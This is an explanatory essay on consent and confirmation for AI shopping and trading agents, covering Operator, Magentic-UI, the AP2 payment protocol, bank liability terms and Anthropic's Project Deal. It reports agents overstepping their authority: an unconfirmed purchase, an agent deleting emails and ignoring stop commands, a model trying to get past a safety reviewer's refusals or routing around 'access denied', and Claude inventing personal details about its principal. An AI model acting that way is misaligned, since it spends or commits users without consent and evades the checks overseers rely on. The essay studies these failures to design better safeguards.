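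OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was still examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and promised stricter requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

### Where the question comes

An assistant that asks for confirmation before the final step can do the preparation alone. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives the example of buying shoes. The agent can search the shops and go to the checkout page without asking, but it needs confirmation before the click that completes the purchase. Similarly, it drafts an email and then asks whether to send it. OpenAI decided which steps need confirmation by considering how much a mistake could harm the user or others and how easily it could be reversed. It barred Operator from some tasks, including buying and selling shares.

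Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) print a shorter rule in *Morae*, taken from a public collection of prompts on GitHub. They used it in a field study of a browser agent with four blind and low-vision people. The rule requires confirmation before the final step of any task with "external side effects", and its examples include purchases, appointments and messages. It does not require confirmation for intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart.

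It makes sense for a rule about commitments to leave out the cart, because the shop has no claim until the order is placed. But the agent chooses the product before then. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours. Follow-up interviews showed that participants had been unaware of the alternatives in 95% of such cases. A question at checkout would have shown them only the chosen product to accept or reject. Peng and colleagues therefore built Morae, an agent that pauses when it reaches a choice the user hasn't settled.

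Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI sorts acts mainly by whether anyone can undo them. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe it, every proposed act passes through an "action guard", which works from labels that the developer has given to each type of act:

- If the act is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, the user must approve it.
- If it is never irreversible, such as scrolling, it goes ahead.
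- If it may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a second language model judges whether the user needs to approve it.

Ordering eggs, sending a message from a web page and accepting a meeting all usually end with a button click, so they depend on the second model's judgement. That model might let a meeting through because the user can cancel it later, even though the people invited may already have rearranged their day.

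OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, sets out three levels of user involvement. The user must personally take the last step of changing a password. For actions such as logging in to a site or uploading a file, an explicit request at the start is enough. But the agent should always ask immediately before a financial transaction, or before sending anything that represents the user to a third party. So even if the user had told it to buy the eggs, the agent would still ask at checkout. To limit unnecessary questions, the guide lets the agent ask for one confirmation covering several well-defined actions.

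| Act | Prompt printed by Peng and colleagues | Magentic-UI, from Mozannar and colleagues | Developer guide from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a cart | Go ahead | Second model judges | Go ahead |
| Placing the order | Ask | Second model judges | Ask |
| Sending a message | Ask | Second model judges | Ask |
| Making an appointment | Ask | Second model judges | Ask if it involves contacting someone or medical care |

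All of these rules depend on the assistant reading the page correctly. Had Operator asked Fowler about the eggs, it might have asked him to approve $19.68. When he had it look for a cheaper internet plan, it reported one for $13 a month. The page actually offered a plan $13 cheaper than the $68 he was paying, and Operator had missed the minus sign. A yes to "switch to the $13 plan?" would have cost him about $55 a month, and $71 once the introductory period ended. (Operator did find that later increase in the small print after he asked for the full price.)

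### How often the agents ask

OpenAI publishes safety reports, called system cards, with its models. These give the agent's confirmation recall, the share of cases needing a confirmation in which it asked for one. OpenAI measured this for the original Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories.

| Agent or model | General score | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | Not given | Not given |
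| Operator with a newer model, May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The May figures come from a rerun of the January test (OpenAI, 2025), so they suggest that OpenAI had largely fixed the problem with purchases. Small differences in the general score mean little. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists the May version of Operator at 92.1% instead of 94%, and OpenAI calls the new agent's 91% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were not real. Recall also doesn't measure over-asking, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

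The 98% confirmation rate in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) would mean about one unconfirmed order a year for someone who shops weekly, if the test results carry over to groceries. That order would usually be correct, so the missing question would do no harm. Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI ran it on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse, and the other five included an email to the wrong person and a wrong item in a food order. If Operator with confirmations skipped 8% of the necessary questions at random, and users caught every error they saw, about one task in 100 would still go wrong (0.13 × 0.08). This fits OpenAI's estimate that confirmations cut the risk by roughly 90%.

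But an agent probably doesn't skip confirmation at random. If it takes "find" to mean "buy", it may also conclude that the user has already agreed to the purchase, and so buy without asking. Confirmation would then be least reliable when the agent has misunderstood the request, which is when the user most needs it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a harder test, which counts bad outcomes instead of questions. Models work in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, though every task has a safe solution. Without a written confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases. With the policy in its instructions, which is the default for users, it did so in 7.4%. The policy lowered the rate from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained to take more care over consequential acts. For unauthorised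 messages to outsiders, Sol's rate fell from 12.9% to 8.4% and Astra's from 1.7% to 1.4%. OpenAI designed the tests to cause mistakes, so everyday rates should be lower. Still, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases despite a recall of 98%, which shows how much a good score depends on the difficulty of the test.

Operator became part of ChatGPT in July 2025, and its successors still ask the user before making purchases or sending important messages. Other companies have moved some of these decisions away from the user. Examples are the automated check in Anthropic's coding tool and OpenClaw's newer standing instructions.

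### The deleted inbox

The OpenClaw user who had to run to her computer to save her inbox was Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she later said that during context compaction the agent had lost her instruction to ask first. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. If the summary leaves out "ask me first", the model carries on as if the user had never said it.

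Yue's explanation shows why the agent didn't ask first, but it explains less well why the agent didn't obey the commands to stop that she sent while it was working. The database's short entry describes an attempt to delete emails but doesn't establish how many the agent deleted.

Long-running work creates a similar problem even when no instruction disappears. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that follow up on work by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI tested them on chains of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the user saying so. The share of runs that included a moderate overstep, such as an unrequested edit to a shared document, was 8.6% with five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% with ten. When changes of permission were explicit, the dots responded correctly in all 17 cases.

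### Requested and enforced confirmation

Fowler was relying on a rule from OpenAI, and Yue on one she had given the model herself. Both are examples of requested confirmation, which works only if the model retains the rule, identifies when it applies and stops. When the model failed to do this, nothing else prevented it from acting.

With enforced confirmation, the program that carries out the model's actions holds back a click or deletion until the user approves it. If Yue's mail software had required her approval for each batch of deletions, the agent could not have deleted anything without it, even after forgetting her instruction. Fowler could have had similar protection by removing his saved cards, because Operator would then have needed him to enter one. A card's spending limit is also enforced, but it doesn't involve asking the user.

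OpenAI shows how to write such checks in a newer edition of its developer guide. In one example, a model fills in a form to make a visitor badge for someone called Mira. The surrounding code gives the model standing authority to type "Mira" in the name field and click "Create badge", and blocks everything else. In a booking demonstration, the application asks for approval before it submits the reservation.

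In another example, the software checks a button's position again just before clicking, in case the page has changed since the approval. A shopping assistant needs the same protection for prices. If the principal has approved $19.68 and the final bill is $31.43, the software should refuse to pay. It must get the total from the shop rather than from the model that misread it. Even then, the software can guarantee only that the question reaches the principal, who may not read it.

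Recognising which acts to hold back is harder. On an ordinary website, the click that places an order is hard for software to distinguish from any other click. OpenAI now recommends that GPT-6 Astra operate computers by writing short scripts, and one script can combine several actions. A check on individual clicks would miss an order inside a script, so the software that runs the script must apply the permission rules.

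A second model can help, as in Magentic-UI. OpenAI's version, Auto-review, blocks commands it judges unsafe. The block is enforced, but it still depends on a model's judgement. In tests with dots, OpenAI found Auto-review somewhat weaker where it was unclear what the user had authorised, which was also the problem with the eggs.

The first model may also try to get around a refusal. When Auto-review refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of test runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the software they were using returned a warning or an "access denied" message, Sol looked for another way to proceed in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. An assistant that can't press "Place order" might email the shop instead, so a check on purchases also has to cover outgoing email.

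## Payment mandates: consent given in advance

Asking before every purchase works only if the principal can answer. If concert tickets go on sale while Dana is in a meeting, an assistant that waits for her approval may miss them. She could instead give it standing authority to buy "two concert tickets under £150 in total, this week". But then the ticket seller and the card company would have no evidence of what she allowed except the assistant's claim.

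Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to give other companies better evidence of a user's consent. Under its technical rules, the user signs a record of what her assistant may buy, and those companies check the record before any money moves. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and released version 0.2, which lets assistants pay while the user is away.

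### What the user signs

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls the signed record a mandate and divides it in two. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller, and the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. The assistant drafts both, but Dana approves them on a separate screen run by software with no language model. That software adds a digital signature, a code that shows who approved the record and whether anyone has changed it since.

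If Dana is present, the assistant fills the basket, the seller signs the final order, and she approves that exact order. This is ordinary confirmation with better records. If she will be away, she has no order to approve yet, so she signs "open" mandates that contain limits. When the assistant finds suitable tickets, it uses its own digital key to sign "closed" mandates for that order. The open mandates name the key, so a thief who copied them could not use them.

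| Dana's words | Limit in the open mandates | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| "Two concert tickets" | Two items from a list of acceptable product codes | The seller |
| "Under £150 in total" | A maximum payment of £149.99 | The company that holds her card details, and the card network if it takes part |
| "This week" | An expiry date, and a range of payment dates | The seller and the payment companies |

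She can also restrict which sellers the assistant may use and which card it may charge. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that gives the assistant enough time to finish its task. In one example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the mandates for a $199 pair of trainers have a $200 limit and expire after an hour.

AP2 also allows a simpler arrangement: the assistant's provider signs the mandates once Dana has approved them on the provider's screen. Sellers then have to trust the provider, and the record would be weaker evidence if Dana's dispute were with the provider.

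### One purchase from start to finish

1. Dana describes the tickets. The assistant repeats back what it thinks she wants, and she signs the open mandates.
2. On Wednesday the assistant finds two balcony seats at £68 each with an £8 booking fee, which makes £144. The seller signs this order.
3. The assistant signs closed mandates for the order. Each contains a code computed from the order's contents, so the checks will fail if anyone changes the seats or the price.
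4. The company that holds Dana's card details, perhaps a digital wallet, compares the amount, the seller and the date with her limits. If they match, it issues a payment token for this order.
5. The seller compares the tickets with her list and passes the token to its payment processor, which checks that the token belongs to this order.
6. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

The assistant may not present a second order under the same mandates unless a receipt shows that the first one failed. Otherwise it could buy four tickets by ordering two twice.

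All these checks must run in ordinary code, even at companies that use language models elsewhere. AP2's designers treat every assistant as a possible attacker because they assume nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message overrides a model's instructions. The checks would stop a hijacked assistant from spending £500 on tickets, though it could still choose the worst ones on Dana's list.

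### A fee, a refund and a pillar

Suppose the seats cost £70 each and the booking fee is £12. The payment company must refuse the £152 total, because the limit applies to the whole amount, not just the ticket price. The assistant can then look for cheaper seats or ask Dana to approve the order herself. It should probably ask, since she might be willing to pay another £2. But if the venue charges a fee at the door, that fee won't be in the order and no check will catch it.

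Suppose the tickets cost £144 but are non-refundable. None of AP2's standard limits concerns refunds, so the purchase goes through. The signed order can include the seller's returns policy, which would help prove the terms later, but nobody has to compare them with Dana's wishes. Developers can add new kinds of limit, such as "refundable tickets only". If the seller's software doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat the order as failing, and the seller can ask for Dana's direct approval instead. This is a sensible default, although a user with unusual limits may get many approval requests until sellers' software recognises those limits.

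A bad substitute is harder to prevent. If the balcony sells out, the assistant might find two seats behind a pillar. The seller must refuse the order if the code for those seats isn't on Dana's list. But if the assistant put every seat in the hall on the list, the order passes every check, with Dana's signature on it. AP2 doesn't specify how an assistant should turn her words into a list of codes, and "Balcony RV" may mean nothing to her when she reads it on her phone. A seller who is unsure what she wants can insist that she confirm, but a seller with unsold pillar seats has little reason to ask her.

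### The criticism of August 2026

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider of the instruction, and the payment service of the charge. These records may all be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The retailer accepted the order because the user had given the agent access to her account weeks earlier, and only the provider knew that she had forbidden the purchase. Fowler's egg order went wrong in much the same way.

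Luitel proposes sending the restriction along with the agent. The provider would turn the request into limits that other companies can check, such as a 15-minute search with no purchase. The user would approve them, and the provider would sign a record tying the limits to her account and to that agent. Every company involved would log the same temporary reference number for the job. At checkout, the retailer would check the limits and block the order, even if the agent had wider access to the account. The user would receive a plain-language receipt saying that her agent had tried to buy something and failed.

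AP2 already does part of this, as Luitel acknowledges, because it can show which limits the user approved and what each company saw. But the specification explicitly leaves out who bears a loss, how long companies must keep the evidence and how anyone retrieves it. It describes its purpose as supplying evidence that helps card networks decide who is responsible. That is a reasonable limit for a technical standard, but it does little to help Dana if the seller has deleted the record by the time she complains.

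In principle, AP2 would have prevented the shirt purchase. A seller must receive a checkout mandate before completing an order, and a user who asked only for a search would not have signed one. AP2 offers no protection when the assistant uses a saved card at a shop that doesn't follow the protocol. Luitel's remedy also works only if the retailer checks for the signed limits.

Wider adoption would help. The FIDO Alliance has also received Verifiable Intent, a related design that Mastercard developed with Google. Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, calls the two contributions a pivotal step towards a common foundation for trust. In the US Senate, Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 that would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct the government's standards institute to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had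 delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require records to be linked across companies.

### Who pays when the assistant had access

Two American statutes govern most disputes over payments that a consumer says she didn't authorise. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers electronic payments from a bank account, including debit card payments, and the Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards.

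Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a customer who promptly reports a stolen card or password usually loses no more than $50. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave the person who made it her "card, code, or other means of access", unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the Act, makes her fully liable even if that person exceeds what she allowed. If Dana lends a cousin her debit card to withdraw $40 and he takes $400, she is liable for the full $400.

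The Act dates from 1978 and refers to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. If Dana gives an assistant her bank login and it makes a transfer, she probably pays under either of two readings. A court might decide that she gave the login to the company that runs the assistant. Or it might treat the assistant as her tool, as the American rules on software contracts do, and conclude that she made the transfer herself.

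But if a thief steals the login from that company's computers, the transfer would probably be unauthorised, because Dana never gave the thief access. Prompt injection falls awkwardly between these cases, because a scammer causes the payment but the assistant makes it with access that Dana provided.

A credit cardholder owes at most $50 if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Fowler would have had trouble meeting the second condition because he received the eggs.

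If Dana paid from an American bank account, the cases would probably come out like this:

| What happens | Does AP2 stop it? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The order comes to £152 | Yes | Nobody, because no money moves |
| The tickets are non-refundable and she can't go | No | Dana |
| The seats are behind a pillar but on her signed list | No | Dana |
| The assistant uses her bank login to buy outside the protocol | No | Dana, until she tells the bank to stop accepting its transfers |
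| A thief uses a login stolen from the assistant's provider | No | Mostly the bank, if she reports it in time |

The pillar seats resemble a case in *Your AI agent has a wallet* (Wagman, 2026), in which an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user authorised the spending and the airline supplied what the agent ordered, so it is unclear under existing rules who bears the loss. Wagman suggests settling this in advance, for example by assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For the pillar seats, that might be the assistant's provider, which could have programmed the assistant to point out a restricted view, or the seller, if the listing didn't mention the pillar.

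### What the banks have put in their terms

Some American banks initially restricted AI agents' access. In October, Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi did not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its platforms. Bank of America said it would keep its restrictions until it had worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises.

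In November Citi changed its online user agreement to caution customers against using outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). A Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, says that if a customer has given such an agent access, Citi treats everything it does as the customer's own act and holds her responsible even if someone hacks the agent. A blog post by Inteligencia (2026), *AI Agent Liability*, says that PNC and Citizens also hold customers liable for what agents do with their accounts. On 24 November Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, as PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported.

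These are second-hand summaries, and a court would go by the exact wording of each agreement. As summarised, making a customer pay when an agent she gave account access overspends mostly repeats what the Electronic Fund Transfer Act already provides. Making her pay for a hacker's theft goes further. The Act forbids agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers, so that part of Citi's terms looks much harder to enforce against a consumer who reports the theft promptly. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were shifting these losses unfairly.

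### The ChatGPT wallet

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, describes a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a security check such as a fingerprint. Her approval creates a record of what she authorised. The card network then supplies a substitute card number for the payment, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) explains. At launch, only American ChatGPT Pro subscribers could use the wallet.

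The wallet therefore gives the assistant no standing authority to spend. If Dana had the wallet, her assistant could find the tickets during her meeting, but she would have to look at her phone to buy them. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. In June, *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, 2026) described plans to let users set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent can pay and choose when it needs approval.

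According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to the merchant and preserve the card's existing dispute protections. Those protections help if the seller sends a defective item. They are unlikely to help Dana, who approved two pillar seats with her fingerprint and received exactly what was ordered.

### Permission to pay and permission to subscribe

A spending limit controls what leaves Dana's account, but she can owe much more than she pays today. Suppose the ticket seller offers a fan club membership that is free for the first month and then costs £8 a month, with a minimum term of a year. If the seller lists the membership as a separate item, the order contains three items instead of two, and AP2's check on the goods rejects it. If the seller puts the membership in the small print of a "members' price" for the tickets, the order still shows two tickets at £144. Every check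 passes, and Dana owes another £88 over the next eleven months.

AP2 lets Dana authorize the assistant to reuse a payment mandate at set intervals, such as monthly, up to a maximum number of times and within a total budget. This suits a subscription she has already chosen, but it limits only the payments, not what she owes under the contract. If she allows three monthly payments and the contract runs for twelve months, the fourth payment fails and she falls into arrears. American law also treats the payment and the contract separately. A consumer can stop a recurring payment from her bank account by giving the bank three business days' notice, but she still has to cancel the contract with the seller.

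Authority to buy the tickets doesn't include authority to join the club, for the same reason that Tom's authority to book one dinner didn't cover four more. The signed mandate could help Dana. The seller had to check a list that contained only two tickets, so it would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed she wanted a membership too. A card payment alone wouldn't give her that evidence.

It would be better to stop the assistant from subscribing in the first place. A developer could add a limit that rejects any order with a renewal, a minimum term or a cancellation charge, and sellers whose software didn't recognise the limit would have to refuse the order or ask Dana. When asking about the fan club, the seller should show her the £8 monthly charge, the £88 she would owe in the first year and how to cancel, because "£0 today" would be accurate but would omit these terms.

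## Project Deal: bargaining with no further consent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 employees of the company, which makes the Claude models, let AI agents trade their belongings. The agents had much looser authority than a payment mandate gives. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes, and the agents then found trading partners, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone for further approval.

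In the interview, Claude asked what the volunteer wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how the agent should behave. One employee wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", because the other traders would be colleagues. Another wanted hard bargaining and low opening offers. A third, Rowan, asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Each volunteer's answers became their agent's written instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, plus what the agent had earned from sales and minus what it had spent.

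The market ran in Slack, the office messaging program. Agents took turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents listed more than 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, an average of about $22 a deal. The employees then handed over the goods at a party.

### Four markets, one of them real

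Anthropic ran four parallel copies of the market to test whether a stronger model would get its principal better deals. It compared Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, with Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

| Run | Model behind each agent | Visible to participants during trading | Goods changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opus | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus or Haiku, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus or Haiku, at random | No | No |
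| D | Opus | No | No |

Participants could follow runs A and B, but they didn't know which run was real or how the runs differed. After the trading, Anthropic showed them their results from all four runs and asked for their opinions. It revealed that run A was the real one only after they had answered, so they couldn't favour the goods they were about to receive. Because run A was the real one, nobody lost real money through having the weaker model.

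### Bad bargains that nobody noticed

The stronger model got better deals. In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Someone who sold three items and bought three through Haiku would have been about $15 worse off than with Opus. Anthropic warns that these estimates could be too high if Opus agents also found better opportunities.

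The clearest example is Celine's broken folding bike, which an Opus agent sold to Rowan for $65 in one run and a Haiku agent sold to him for $38 in another. Celine received $27 less from the Haiku agent's sale, and Rowan kept that money.

The ratings did not reflect the gap. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning that it favoured neither side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their results from the Opus run and 11 those from the Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce.

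This may be partly because the participants were asked about fairness, and a price of $38 can be fair to both sides even if a better negotiator would have got $65. The participants could at least compare the results of all four runs. An ordinary user would see only her own agent's deal, so she would find it even harder to tell that the agent had done badly.

Asking for approval would not have solved this. If Celine's agent had asked whether to accept $38, she might well have said yes, because she could not have known about the $65. An agent can stay within its authority and still bargain poorly. Celine would probably have benefited more from seeing what similar bikes had sold for, or from knowing beforehand that a weaker model would represent her.

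Anthropic chose the models, and participants could not make up the difference by telling their agents to be tough either. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave these instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in the interview.

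### How far a short interview can authorise

After a ten-minute interview, an agent still has to guess most of what its principal wants. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books for employees in six offices, measured how well agents guess. Each participant talked with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read and also ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with the participant's on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, and random guesses would get about half of them right, so the agents got only about five more pairs right than chance would. Anthropic nevertheless calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals, not because they traded badly.

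In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modelled his preferences so accurately, but he had no obvious use for a second board. If he had said that he liked snowboarding and would buy equipment, the agent had authority to buy the board, and the colleague who sold it was entitled to the money. The agent did not know that he already had one. A longer interview might not have revealed this, since few people think to list what they own, but he would have spotted the problem at once if the agent had shown him the advertisement.

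The strangest purchase was also the most clearly authorized. Mikaela told her agent that it could buy one thing under $5 as a gift to itself. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic now keeps in the office on Claude's behalf. A human agent would need specific consent to spend his principal's money on himself. Mikaela had given that consent, with a price limit and a named recipient. She had also deliberately left the choice of gift to the agent, so she had little basis for objecting to what it chose.

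The day out with a dog is harder to justify. One employee's agent offered colleagues a free day with her dog, and another employee's agent accepted after a long discussion. In it, the agent acting for an employee called Alé wrote that life had been busy since "moving into my new place" and mentioned a chair with a long story behind it. Anthropic says that Claude made up details in the exchange, and suspects it was playing the part of a human chatting online. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's earlier experiment with a small office shop, the Claude-based shopkeeper claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

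The people and the dog had their day out, so the invented details apparently did no harm. But someone arranging to hand over a dog might reasonably care whether the other person has just moved house. Permission to arrange an outing covers choosing a day and a meeting place, but not inventing facts about the principal, just as Gaskell's permission to find sponsors didn't cover inventing press coverage. The $100 budget gave no protection because the outing was free, yet the arrangement committed two people to giving up their time, and one of them to looking after an animal, without either's approval.

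An agent can also be more generous than its principal would be. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Financial Times story, some of the more cooperative agents in the book swap accepted titles their principals had ranked lower so that every agent could bring home a book. The employee who wanted to seem nice might have approved. Someone who had only described their taste in novels had not clearly agreed to take a book they wanted less for a colleague's sake, although the event was meant to send everyone home with one they would enjoy.

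### Why the wide authority caused little trouble

Participants had little to lose. An agent could spend the $100 that Anthropic had provided and sell belongings its principal had already offered for sale. Everyone had volunteered, and Anthropic jokes that its staff may be unusually willing to let AI play a part in their lives. Buyers and sellers worked in the same office, so anyone with a complaint could easily find the other person. Anthropic had also promised beforehand that participants would exchange the goods their agents agreed on in the real run, though nobody could tell during the trading which run that was.

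The third parties in Project Deal had also consented, because every buyer and seller had joined a market in which agents made the final decision. Nobody could therefore mistake an agent's provisional agreement for its principal's approval. The caterer in Manchester, by contrast, had no way of knowing what Gaskell's principals allowed.

All the agents also ran on models from one company, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. Agents in other markets may be less cooperative. 凤凰网 reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and that in one of them an agent tried to get the other side's private information through prompt injection.

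Even without hostile instructions, agents can close deals that their principals can't honour. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents each. Accepting an offer did not reserve the item, so a seller had to keep track of what it had already promised. The instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. All five models tested nevertheless tried to promise the same item to several buyers. One seller agent promised its only tablet to two people. When agents had sales and purchase targets with deadlines, the number of such attempts rose from 71 to 107.

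Under the ordinary instructions, 27% of the agreed deals counted as completed even though a tested agent had at least one safety failure. Some of these failures, such as sending a photograph without choosing the privacy setting, were much less serious than a double sale. None of the tested models was Claude, and the principals and goods were simulated. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat Project Deal's 186 closed deals as evidence that its agents behaved well. The handover is better evidence of that, because a seller who had promised one snowboard to two colleagues would have had to face both of them at the party.

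Anthropic says in a footnote to its account of agents trading without approval that the experiment "doesn't reflect how we think agents should be deployed in the real world". In another footnote, it says the invented details illustrate the risks of using such a system outside an experiment without additional safeguards. By October 2026 the company was considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, according to 凤凰网. It had also explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules. For the dog's day out, those rules would have needed to cover what the agent could say about its principal as well as what it could spend.

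### What satisfaction afterwards says about consent

Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for an agent like this. Only 52 people finished the survey, so the 46% is probably about 24 people. All of them worked for the company that made the agents, and they traded with money it gave them. Their answers are weak evidence of what a member of the public would want from an agent spending $2,000 of her savings on a used car.

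Participants also took the survey before exchanging the items, so they were judging descriptions and prices without having used what they bought.

Even a larger and better-timed survey wouldn't show whether the agents had enough authority, because people can enjoy the result of something they never authorised. Alé may have been delighted with the day out and still object to the story about moving house. Conversely, the second snowboard may have been within the agent's authority even though its owner didn't need it. Someone who gives the dog's day out top marks without having read the messages also hasn't ratified what the agent wrote.

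Satisfaction is more useful for deciding what to authorise next time. Before revealing the results, Anthropic could have shown participants each proposed deal and asked whether they would have approved it. Someone who would have approved every book under $10 could reasonably let an agent buy such books without asking. The snowboarder would have rejected the board. Before the next market opened, his agent could have asked him about equipment he already owned.

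## A trial of three permission designs: what users allow and refuse

A participant in Project Deal who would have approved every cheap book could have given the agent a rule approving them all and stopped answering questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested how well such rules protect people. The 113 participants were Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each spent about 11 minutes on the study, most of it supervising a simulated assistant through a day of travel.

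The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven belonged to the tasks it had been given, such as replying to a dinner host and booking a $35 ride to the airport. Seven went beyond those tasks, and Yan counted them as overreach. The assistant tried to call the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, post publicly about the trip, permanently delete an old timesheet, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages. Participants used one of three designs:

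- **Approval of each action (34 people).** The participant pressed "Allow" or "Deny" for all 18 actions.
- **Model review (44 people).** A language model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the participant.
- **Standing rules (35 people).** Before the day began, the participant chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five routine actions, such as calendar edits, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

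The reviewing model sent all seven overreach actions to the participant, so a person decided on every one in that group too. The trial therefore doesn't show how well a model would do if it made the final decisions.

### What went through

| | Approval of each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
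| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for the mix and order of actions, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap with approval of each action remained statistically reliable. Participants in all three groups let the assistant finish nearly all of the assigned work.

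The rules cut the number of questions from 18.0 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time. Compared with approving each action, they saved an estimated 12.9 seconds, but the interval ran from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use because people write the rules only once. That is plausible, but the trial covered a single day.

Most of the overreach went ahead because users approved it when asked. The 35 participants with standing rules faced 245 overreach actions between them. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the remaining 199 and approved 133, bringing the total that went ahead to 148.

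Participants with standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% under approval of each action and 46.1% under model review. Some of this difference may be because people who had chosen "never" were not asked. But that can't explain why standing rules gave weaker protection overall, since the blocking rate counts everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed that any action they were asked about had already passed a check. The trial can't test this, because the designs also differed in when people decided, how much each decision covered and how many routine questions they saw.

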